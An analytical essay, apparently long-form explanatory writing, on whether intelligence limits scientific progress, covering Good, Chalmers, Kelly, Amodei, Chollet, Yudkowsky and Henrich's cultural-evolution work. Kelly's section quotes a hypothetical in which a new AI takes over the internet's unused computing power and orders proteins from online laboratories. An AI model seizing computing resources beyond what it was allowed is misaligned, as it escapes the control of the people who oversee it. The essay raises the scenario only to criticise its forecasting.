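# The argument that intelligence is not the bottleneck on scientific progress

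## What it means to call something the bottleneck on science

In the debate over whether intelligence is the bottleneck on scientific progress, a bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the pace of progress, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. The two sides disagree about how much a far more intelligent AI would do for science. Those who argue that intelligence is not the bottleneck expect only a modest gain, because they think progress is limited mostly by data, instruments, slow experiments and knowledge that communities accumulate over generations. Their opponents expect a large gain, because they think such an AI would learn more from each observation and find ways around the other shortages.

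The question became practical in 2026. In July, the economics writer Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open mathematics problem, while daily life had barely changed and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. The same month, Teslo (2026) argued in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She compared medicine to housing, where prices have risen despite decades of better building technology. In October, Smith (2026) confidently took the opposite side in *A golden age of science is coming*, arguing that AI can do things that human researchers cannot do even in groups.

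### Good's intelligence explosion

The high expectations go back to a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called this rapid rise in AI ability an intelligence explosion and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

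Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already forecast an "explosive development in science", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". An editor of the volume objected in a bracketed comment after the essay that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, which is a poor example because a field can also fail to progress when there is nothing in it to find.

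The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the assumptions behind Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He considers the most important to be the "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain yields only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, the gains die out and there is no explosion. A further assumption is that other abilities rise along with the ability to design AI. Most abilities that people care about, including the ability to do science, do not amplify themselves, so they explode only to the extent that they rise with AI design. Good's loop could therefore run exactly as he described inside a computer while cancer research still had to wait for experiments on mice.

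How fast AI would change the world depends heavily on this second link. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy estimates that AI could speed up progress in commercial aviation to at most about 1.4 times the present pace. A century of work at the present pace would take ten years if progress were ten times faster, and about seventy-one years at 1.4 times the pace. The two estimates concern different fields and could both be right, but a society would have far less time to adapt to a tenfold speedup.

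### Raw intelligence and what comes bundled with it

Raw intelligence is the ability to reach correct conclusions and make good plans from given information. Suppose two researchers have the same notes and laboratory, and a month to work. If one reaches more true conclusions and picks a more informative next experiment, that researcher has more raw intelligence. A program that reaches the weaker researcher's conclusions in an hour is only faster, and Chalmers accordingly treats speed and intelligence as independent. Running a thousand copies of the program adds workers without making any of them more intelligent. Raw intelligence also excludes what the program remembers from its reading, which is stored knowledge, and the laboratory, which is equipment.

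The marginal return to intelligence is how much more researchers achieve when intelligence rises a little and everything else stays fixed. Amodei took the phrase from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists usually apply it to labour, land or capital.

Both sides switch between these things. The "powerful AI" of Amodei's essay is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. If such a system transformed biology, its success would not show which of the three advantages was responsible. Amodei's case for high returns to intelligence also mixes talent with number, since he says the tenfold rise in discoveries would follow from having "a lot more talented, creative researchers".

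The claim that more raw intelligence would add little to science doesn't imply that AI would add little, though the sceptics move from one to the other. Smith, on Noahpinion, takes seriously the possibility that individual human minds are already near a ceiling, but still expects large gains from AI. Owners of data centres can run as many artificial workers as they can pay for, and software can find patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. Neither gain requires a single AI to outthink a clever human.

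People sometimes disagree about whether an ability is part of intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, counts unlimited working memory as a separate advantage that people can mostly get from external tools. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that a person with 500 variables in a notebook can still relate only about seven of them at a time. Towell's view fits the definition above better, because a mind that can relate more facts at once will draw different conclusions from the same information. But the disagreement is partly about classification, since someone who counts working memory as a tool will judge human intelligence to be closer to perfect than someone who counts it as part of intelligence.

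### Four forms of the claim

"Intelligence is not the bottleneck" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

To say that intelligence is not the bottleneck can mean that scientists lack the observations they need. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have invented many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose among them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit the available observations equally well. To support this form of the claim, a historian would look for discoveries where rival theories fit everything known until a new measurement distinguished them. Cases where the decisive facts went unused for years count against it. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be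 used for general gene editing. That delay is weaker evidence if biologists needed much of the time to learn how the system works, because that also took observation. A cleaner method is the knowledge-cutoff test, in which researchers train a model only on texts from before a certain date and then ask it to make a later discovery.

Other writers accept that scientists can get the observations but point to how long it takes. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists what a biologist waits for: cell cultures, shipped samples, queues for sequencing machines, mouse colonies that take many months to breed to the right genotype, and months more for ethics and biosafety approvals. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that one can skip all this and solve problems by thinking alone "thinkism." Dsouza makes a more general point in *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, that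 a chemist who runs a reaction lets nature calculate what the electrons and the solvent will do, then reads off part of the answer. A mind without access to the reaction has to simulate it, which often takes an enormous amount of computation.

If this form of the argument is right, fields should differ sharply. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing in mathematics, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The relevant evidence is where time goes in real projects. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports some evidence of this kind from a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. They said that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing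 backlog of untested hypotheses. One would expect such a backlog if experiments set the pace, but also if AI proposes ideas faster than it can judge them. In the second case, better judgment could eliminate most of the backlog without more experiments.

Missing observations and costly experiments can be hard to tell apart. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes a white blood cell that hunts bacteria, constantly sensing and correcting its course. The best current method for studying it kills the cell and measures 20,000 variables once. Repeating that measurement on a million more cells would produce a great deal of data but no continuous record of how one cell steers. Getting that record requires a new instrument, and inventing instruments takes thought as well as money.

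Another form of the claim places the knowledge in cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique built up over generations that no individual could have invented alone. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that, if one were scaled up to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall. According to Noahpinion, nobody at Zeiss knows how the firm does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins makes the stronger claim that discovery involves deciding what counts as data, which requires belonging to a community of practising scientists. His example is BACON, a program said in the 1980s to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which found a pattern in data that already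 fitted the laws.

Evidence for the cultural form would come from comparing equally able minds with and without access to an accumulated tradition. Natural experiments, in which a historical event changed one input to science for reasons unrelated to its output, can supply such comparisons. Even strong evidence of this kind would leave open whether AI faces the same limit, because an AI might absorb a tradition much faster than an apprentice does. Smith suggests that software could learn the tricks nobody can write down if workers wore recording glasses and gloves while sensors tracked the plant, but he reports no factory where this has happened.

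The last form differs from the others in holding that human minds are already near the best possible, so there is little more raw intelligence to be had. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence in a way that suits this view. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* shortens the definition to "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". That is close to sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Efficiency has a maximum, and in March 2026 Chollet suggested that improving on smart humans is like making an already round ball rounder. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, reach a similar view through irreducible error, the prediction error that even the best predictor can't remove because the necessary information is missing. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people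 at forecasting elections.

Intelligence could be the bottleneck even if it had a ceiling, because the scarcest input might also be impossible to increase. Researchers could test the claim that there is a ceiling by giving people and machines the same information and measuring how far the best machine outperforms the people. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit. That is a reasonable starting presumption, but it does not replace the test.

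### Necessary, limiting, slowing, preventing

An input can be necessary without being in short supply. In Amodei's illustration, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes, though planes are not always what it lacks. Every advance in biology has required both experiments and a clever person, but this does not show that a shortage of either set the pace.

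An input can be necessary without being the bottleneck, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how easily the two are confused. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, stresses that AlphaFold learned from data that took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years of laboratory work to produce. The data were necessary, but once they existed, biologists still couldn't predict most other structures because they lacked a good enough way to learn from them. Better inference therefore helped a great deal at that point. One input can replace another to varying degrees, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

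A second confusion is between slowing progress and preventing rapid progress. Chalmers quotes a calculation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the intelligence explosion, published in 1996 and later abandoned. In it, artificial researchers double the speed of their own hardware after two years, then, being twice as fast, after one more year, then after six months, then three. The infinite series takes four years. If some obstacle made every step 50% longer, the series would take six years and progress would still accelerate throughout. If instead each new generation of chips needed an extra six months in a factory, however fast its designers were, the steps would take 30 months, 18, 12, 9, and so on down towards six. The infinite series would then never finish, but speed would still end up roughly quadrupling every year.

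The effect of an obstacle therefore depends on whether it multiplies the length of each step or adds a fixed amount to it. The research group Forethought argues that data shortages would multiply the length of each step in a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms and data methods with the stock of chips held roughly fixed. Such shortages would delay the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. An experiment on living animals seems more likely to add a fixed amount of time. Bottlenecks can still coexist with fast progress. Amodei accepts that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten, but he still hopes that most diseases will be defeated within five to ten years of powerful AI.

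### A project of one hundred days

How much AI could speed up research depends heavily on the share of the work it can accelerate. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent on thinking and 70 on experiments that must be done in sequence. For such cases, Duraisamy borrows Amdahl's law from computer design. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *S* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times as fast. With *f* at 0.3 and infinitely fast thinking, the project becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Duraisamy gets the same figure for aviation, where he guesses that AI could address 30% of the difficulty. For pure mathematics he guesses 90%, which gives a factor of ten.

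The formula treats AI purely as a source of speed and leaves the experiments alone. A better thinker might also need fewer of them. If the number falls to a fraction *r* of what it was, the speed-up becomes 1 / (*f*/*S* + (1 − *f*)*r*), and the picture changes:

| What changes | Thinking (days) | Experiments (days) | Total (days) | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.00 |
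| Thinking is ten times as fast | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Better thinking at the old speed, half the experiments | 30 | 35 | 65 | 1.54 |
| Thinking takes no time, half the experiments | 0 | 35 | 35 | 2.86 |
| Thinking takes no time, a tenth of the experiments | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14.3 |

Intelligence that halves the number of experiments needed saves more time than infinitely fast thinking that still requires all of them, even if the more intelligent thinker works at the old speed. Sceptics who quote the 1.43-fold speedup assume that *r*, the share of experiments still needed, stays at 1, while optimists who expect a speedup of tenfold or more assume that it falls very low. Duraisamy accepts that the proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold.

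The gain in the lower rows also depends on the experiments being run one after another. If a laboratory can run them all at the same time, halving their number saves money but not time. Choosing better trials also doesn't shorten a required five-year follow-up, unless an earlier measurement can stand in for the final outcome.

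## Arguments from the pace of experiments

People have disagreed since at least 2008 about how many experiments a much better thinker would still need and how quickly it could get through them. In September of that year, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave a sceptical answer in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

### Kelly's two essays on thinkism

Kelly argues against the Singularity, the idea that an intelligence explosion would quickly lead to solutions to every technical problem, by 2045 at the latest in the version he describes. He sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would stop people from building a machine smarter than themselves, and he thinks it may arrive long before 2045. But he expects that "not much" would happen the day after it arrived.

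Kelly quotes one of his opponents' scenarios, in which a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to online laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced technology.

Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Researchers need a great many experiments to learn how something works, and thinking cannot supply the missing data. So no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature. Nor could an AI get fusion working in a day by studying every nuclear fission experiment ever done. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter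 than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Simulations help, but researchers have to check them against the real thing, which runs at its own pace. Kelly (2017), restating the case nine years later, added that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out.

In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly shifts the argument from experiments to people. He says that IQ is overrated in science, that the most imaginative researchers often succeed where the smartest fail, and that sometimes the person who succeeds is the one who keeps repeating an experiment until it works. He expects intelligence to become a commodity and humans to supply the imagination, perseverance and intuition. This is a weaker argument against AI than the original one, because someone who thinks of better hypotheses from the same information has more raw intelligence as defined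 above, whatever their IQ, and perseverance is easy for software.

### Missing data and slow cells

Kelly's examples mix two of the claims distinguished earlier, that scientists lack observations and that experiments take time, and these problems have different remedies. A researcher who lacks an observation might find it in an old paper or think of a quick way to get it, but one who needs mice to grow old has to wait even if they know exactly which experiment to run. The collider is an example of missing observations, since a collision is over almost instantly and the delay comes from building the machine.

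The Higgs boson is a good test of the collider example. Physicists predicted the particle in 1964 and found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider. The prediction was new and came from theory, so Kelly exaggerates when he says that physicists without a collider would know nothing new. But theorists had also proposed alternatives that did not include the particle, and physicists needed a collider to find out whether it existed.

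The 48 years between the prediction of the Higgs boson and its discovery are a poor measure of how long the experiment took. The United States Congress cancelled one collider in 1993. CERN's member states approved a smaller one, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it first collided protons in 2009. After high-energy running began in 2010, the discovery took a little over two years. Better designers and planners might have saved much of the earlier time, but building a collider would still have taken years.

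Kelly's telomere example was already wrong when he used it. He says that no amount of thinkism will discover how telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, "fall off". In 1971 the Soviet biologist Alexey Olovnikov worked out by reasoning that chromosomes should shorten each time a cell divides, because the enzymes that copy DNA can't copy the very end of a strand. He suggested that this was why human cells in culture stop dividing after a limited number of divisions. Biologists reported the shortening in ageing human cells in 1990. Olovnikov's reasoning depended on earlier experiments, and how far telomeres explain the ageing of a whole person is still an open question, so Kelly is right that laboratory work was needed both before and after.

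The fusion example is also odd, because fission splits heavy atoms while fusion joins light ones. An AI trying to design a fusion reactor would study the decades of experiments on fusion itself. Those experiments may or may not contain enough information to design a working reactor, but Kelly gives no reason to think they don't.

His claim about calendar time holds up better, but how much it rules out depends on the animal and the question. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days, so fifty generations fit into a year and a half. A mouse lives for two or three years, so in five years researchers could complete only about two experiments in a row testing whether a drug extends its life. The same test in humans takes decades.

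Kelly argues almost entirely against discovery within hours or days. At most he rules out instant discoveries in the first year after a smarter AI appears, and he agrees that AI can accelerate science. He says immortality would take many generations of experiments but gives no estimate for cancer, and a cure in five years would be consistent with his whole essay. Part of the scenario he mocks has come closer than he expected. AlphaFold, which took a human team years to build, now predicts the shapes of most proteins quickly, though the self-assembling device still does not exist.

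### Running experiments side by side and choosing them better

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, similarly divides the question into how much information a thinker needs to reach a given conclusion and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

*Think Twice* lists inventions that arrived long after their ingredients to show that people often miss what is in front of them. The Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The Greeks built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and 1,400 years passed before anyone made something similarly complex. Lenses existed at least 2,700 years ago, long before microscopes. The balloon is the most convincing example because it needs little more than cloth and fire. For the others, it is hard to tell whether people lacked the idea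 or something else. The essay suggests that complex gears may have needed a larger and more stable society, and good microscopes needed clear glass and skilled grinding.

The essay also argues that conclusions can need surprisingly little data. In one experiment, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits of data. But the participants had seen Napoleon many times before, so they only had to pick him out from the faces they already knew. Someone who had never seen him could not have learned what he looked like from the picture. So the example supports only the narrower conclusion that a mind with a lot of relevant knowledge can get by with few new observations. That would still favour an AI that had read the scientific literature.

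*Think Twice* proposes improving experiments by running each one faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. It describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 chemical compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It adds that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand.

In a favourable case, a cleverer researcher can replace about a thousand tests with ten. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 43 years on average. A laboratory with 1,024 dishes could test them all in a month. The cleverer researcher gives each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound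 whose second digit is 1, and so on. The right compound's number has a 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 for each that doesn't, so ten tests run in the same month are enough to identify it.

The test still takes a month, however clever the researcher is. The trick also depends on knowing that exactly one compound works and that mixing the compounds does no harm. If the researcher then has to modify and retest the successful compound repeatedly, each round takes another month, no matter how many dishes the laboratory has.

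A faster mind doesn't remove that wait either. *Think Twice* imagines minds running ten million times faster than ours and says they might measure their calendars in microseconds. To such a mind, a one-month experiment would feel like more than 800,000 years. It could use the time to analyse every earlier result exhaustively and plan for every possible outcome, but eventually it would have nothing left to do except wait.

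The essay cites the Second World War as historical evidence that research can speed up. It says that in six years researchers invented radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and its rough guess is that innovation went three or four times faster than before. This overstates what was invented during the war, because engineers were already building radar in the 1930s and the first jet aircraft flew days before the war began. Wartime research does show that peacetime research was not already going as fast as physical processes allowed. But the essay attributes the acceleration to money, more trained scientists, harder work and working alongside other brilliant people. An AI could reproduce most of these conditions by running many copies of itself, so the example is mainly evidence for the value of numbers and resources.

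A better reply to Kelly is that an intelligent researcher might not need the slow experiment. *Think Twice* argues that medicine could extend life by repairing the damage of ageing faster than it builds up, without first understanding everything about how cells age. Choosing an easier goal like this is a use of intelligence that counting experiments per month would not measure. Researchers would still have to check that the treated animals live longer.

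### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, lies between Kelly and the people he was attacking. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, and for three of them he suggests how intelligence might eventually find a way around the limit:

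| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals | Laboratory methods that replace live animals |
| Lack of data | Particle physics | New instruments, such as a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Predicting chaotic systems | None in general |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials | A better trial system, or less need for trials |
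| Physical laws | The speed of light | None |

In this view, the other limits heavily restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so over time. The forecast therefore depends on how long it takes to find and build ways around those limits, a question Amodei answers in most detail for biology.

He has in mind an AI that does all of a biologist's work, including directing laboratory robots and inventing instruments. The common objection that AI can analyse data but not produce better data applies to a narrower tool. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks talent limits these discoveries. Besides the long delay over CRISPR, he notes that the same few people often make several of them, that many began as small projects nobody thought promising, and that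 most do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time.

These reasons are suggestive, but other explanations remain possible. A scientist who has made one great discovery usually has a better laboratory and more money for the next. And a list of successes does not show how many equally unpromising projects failed.

Amodei concludes that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average speed is the same for 1,000 years in ten as for 100 years in one, but experiments and equipment must go through a certain number of rounds, each with a fixed delay. A single year may be too short for those rounds however many projects run at once, while a decade has time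 for ten times as many.

His forecast for cancer is more ambitious than the trend he bases it on. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. After 100 years of such declines, about 13% of today's death rate would remain (0.98¹⁰⁰). The 95% reduction he considers possible would take 148 years. To achieve it in ten years, AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of the existing trend into that time.

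Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting so small a benefit takes a huge trial. This fits the statistics of trial design. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. He cites the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators approved in nine months, as an example of what is possible.

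Covid vaccines were unusually easy to test, though. In a pandemic, many unvaccinated participants fall ill within months, so researchers can soon compare them with the vaccinated. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, they would have to wait years for enough untreated participants to become ill, even if the drug worked perfectly. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem with ageing in a footnote, where he says that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would show the effect sooner.

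### Critics who expect more

Some readers thought Amodei's forecast was far too cautious. In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that Amodei seems to imagine a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps 100 times faster, and to assume they stay at that level for five to ten years. The critic sees no argument for why progress would stop there.

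In a footnote that the critic quotes, Amodei says that AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because the marginal return to intelligence decreases. This assumes the point in dispute. His evidence from past discoveries concerns human scientists, so it shows at most that somewhat more talent would help, not how many rounds of experiments a mind far beyond any human would need. The critics don't know that number either. Nobody has seen such a mind at work, but that isn't evidence that it would need only a few rounds.

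A forecast can also be low because its author expects people to restrain their use of AI. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, one reader suggests that Amodei may believe in superintelligence but prefer not to use it to reshape society rapidly. Another replies that the two views are incoherent together. Amodei's essay offers some support for the first reader, since he writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb.

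### The forecast in 2026

Amodei repeated the forecast several times in the autumn of 2026, and his wording became stronger. On 23 September he said that curing most diseases in five to ten years might be possible if AI were used at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (界面新闻, 2026). In a November video for investors before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026).

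The November version is a stronger claim than the essay's. The essay's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, but the sentence in the video has no such condition. A disease also becomes a relic only after treatments reach most patients, which takes longer than discovering them. Since Amodei was trying to sell shares, the change in wording is weak evidence that he had learned anything new about biology.

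Pharmaceutical executives responded that AI cannot bypass trials and regulatory approval, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* Amodei had not said that it could, and after the flotation he said that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, though he expected AI to accelerate them substantially. The remaining disagreement is about whether trials can be made short enough to deliver the progress he predicts within ten years. If a drug to prevent Alzheimer's needed a five-year trial, doctors would have to enrol the last participants by about 2031 to have a result in that time, and most patients would still be waiting for the drug.

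## Comparisons between people, apes and cultures

Kelly and Amodei argue about what a far more intelligent mind could do in a laboratory, while other writers look for evidence by comparing minds that already exist. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that culture and environment limit what people achieve, rather than the brain. If the brain were the limit, gifted people should do remarkable things in any surroundings, and the most gifted should far outdo everyone else. Chollet argued that they don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by his research institute, MIRI.

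### Feral children and a gifted person 10,000 years ago

Chollet thinks intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment together, so improving the brain alone would help as little as speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. He also thinks all intelligence is specialised, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about performance across all possible problems. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

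Yudkowsky replies that an AI might need three days to learn to control an octopus's body, which would hardly slow it down. The fact that every learner needs some experience doesn't mean every learner needs a lot.

Chollet's first real-world example is feral children, who grow up without human company and, he writes, can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to society. There are few such cases, most of them poorly documented, and parents may have abandoned some of the children because of an existing disability. Even if Chollet describes them correctly, they show only that a human brain needs culture, not that the quality of the brain makes little difference. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes tried the opposite, raising a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home. After years of coaching she could say about four words. Speech was an unfair test, because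 chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, but chimpanzees that later learned signs also fell far short of human children.

Yudkowsky compares the need for human company to the need for light. The human visual cortex doesn't develop well without visual input in childhood. Light was always present, so there was no selection pressure for a cortex that could develop without it. Children have always grown up among other people too, so their brains may have come to depend on company in the same way. We can't tell from that dependence how much of human intelligence comes from culture, or whether an engineer could build a mind without it.

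Chollet's second example is a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. This is better evidence because human brains have changed little since then while human achievement has changed enormously, so brains can't explain the difference. But better brains might have made the same progress sooner. Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't take the same opportunities one after another, only much faster.

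Chollet also argues that if the brain were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems, but in practice they don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet said that many people today are probably as clever as Einstein but never meet a great problem at the right time, and compared them to Einstein when he was a patent clerk. Einstein is a poor example, because he was still a patent clerk when he published special relativity in 1905. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, who defends parts of Chollet's essay, mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later drifted through clerical jobs. But anyone can choose individual examples to suit their argument. To learn how steeply achievement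 rises with ability, researchers would have to look at everyone, including the many clever people nobody has heard of.

### Explorers who starved

Chollet thinks that civilisation, rather than any individual, solves the large problems. In the Lex Fridman interview he describes it as a problem-solving system that runs on a network of brains and on books, computers and institutions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna have assembled most of the evidence for a similar view. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that an invention doesn't require a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron. People copy what works, make mistakes, combine ideas from different sources and pass on the results. Over generations this produces cumulative culture, including techniques that many of their users don't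 understand.

The experiences of European explorers are a test of what clever people can do without the right culture. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yantruwanta people lived. They made cakes from nardoo, a fern, as the local people did. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, they didn't know that the seed is toxic unless it is first soaked in water. Both men died. The only survivor of their party, John King, found the Yantruwanta, who looked after him for months until rescuers came.

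Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition was a larger disaster. He had two ships and 129 officers and crew, and no European reported seeing any of them alive after July 1845 (Smithsonian Magazine, *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition*). Inuit families lived in the same region. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) contrasts Franklin with the explorers John Ross and James Clark Ross on clothing, diet, shelter and transport. The Rosses' expedition lasted through four Arctic winters from 1829 with help from the Inuit.

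These stories compare people of similar intelligence but different knowledge, so they show how much knowledge helps but little about what greater intelligence would have added. The Rosses also had only about two dozen men to feed, which complicates the Arctic comparison. Better judgment about whom to learn from might have saved Burke. His party could have asked the Yantruwanta how to prepare nardoo, but he considered Aboriginal people inferior.

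### The loss of technology in Tasmania

Tasmanian society seems to have lost technology after it lost contact with its neighbours. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets or fitted cold-weather clothing. They also had no bone tools, though their ancestors had made them for thousands of years. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none in later layers.

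Henrich's explanation is that the population had become too small to preserve difficult skills. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

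If making a good fishing net has an α of 8 and a β of 1, the average skill rises by about 1.1 per generation with 5,000 learners but falls by about 1.2 with 500. The break-even population is about 1,700. A simpler skill with an α of 5 would keep improving even among 500 learners, which fits Henrich's observation that some basic stone tools got slightly better while complex ones disappeared.

The archaeology is in dispute. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich takes as a sign that Tasmanians stopped fishing. He acknowledges a proposal that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, though that would leave it unclear why seal bones continue when fish bones stop. The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, denies that Henrich's argument fits the archaeological data.

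Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticise the model itself in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that people in no known society copy only the best practitioner. When they simulated learning from parents alone, population size no longer affected skill. They add that a shrinking group could make up for lost talent by practising more, or could keep using its nets with slightly less skill.

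Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. This slows change but doesn't alter the break-even population unless *p* is zero. They also cite field evidence that people learn first from their parents and then switch to someone more successful. This answers the objection about parents well, but they leave Tasmania for a separate paper.

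Evidence from elsewhere is stronger. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd found that islands with fewer people had simpler tools around the time of early European contact. Two earlier studies of mainland peoples found no such relationship, but they had no data on contact between groups, and a small group with many neighbours can learn their skills. In laboratory experiments that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, volunteers built up more skill over successive "generations" when they could learn from several people instead of one. When the first generation were experts, later generations lost the skill faster if they had fewer people to copy.

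### Is it better to be social than smart?

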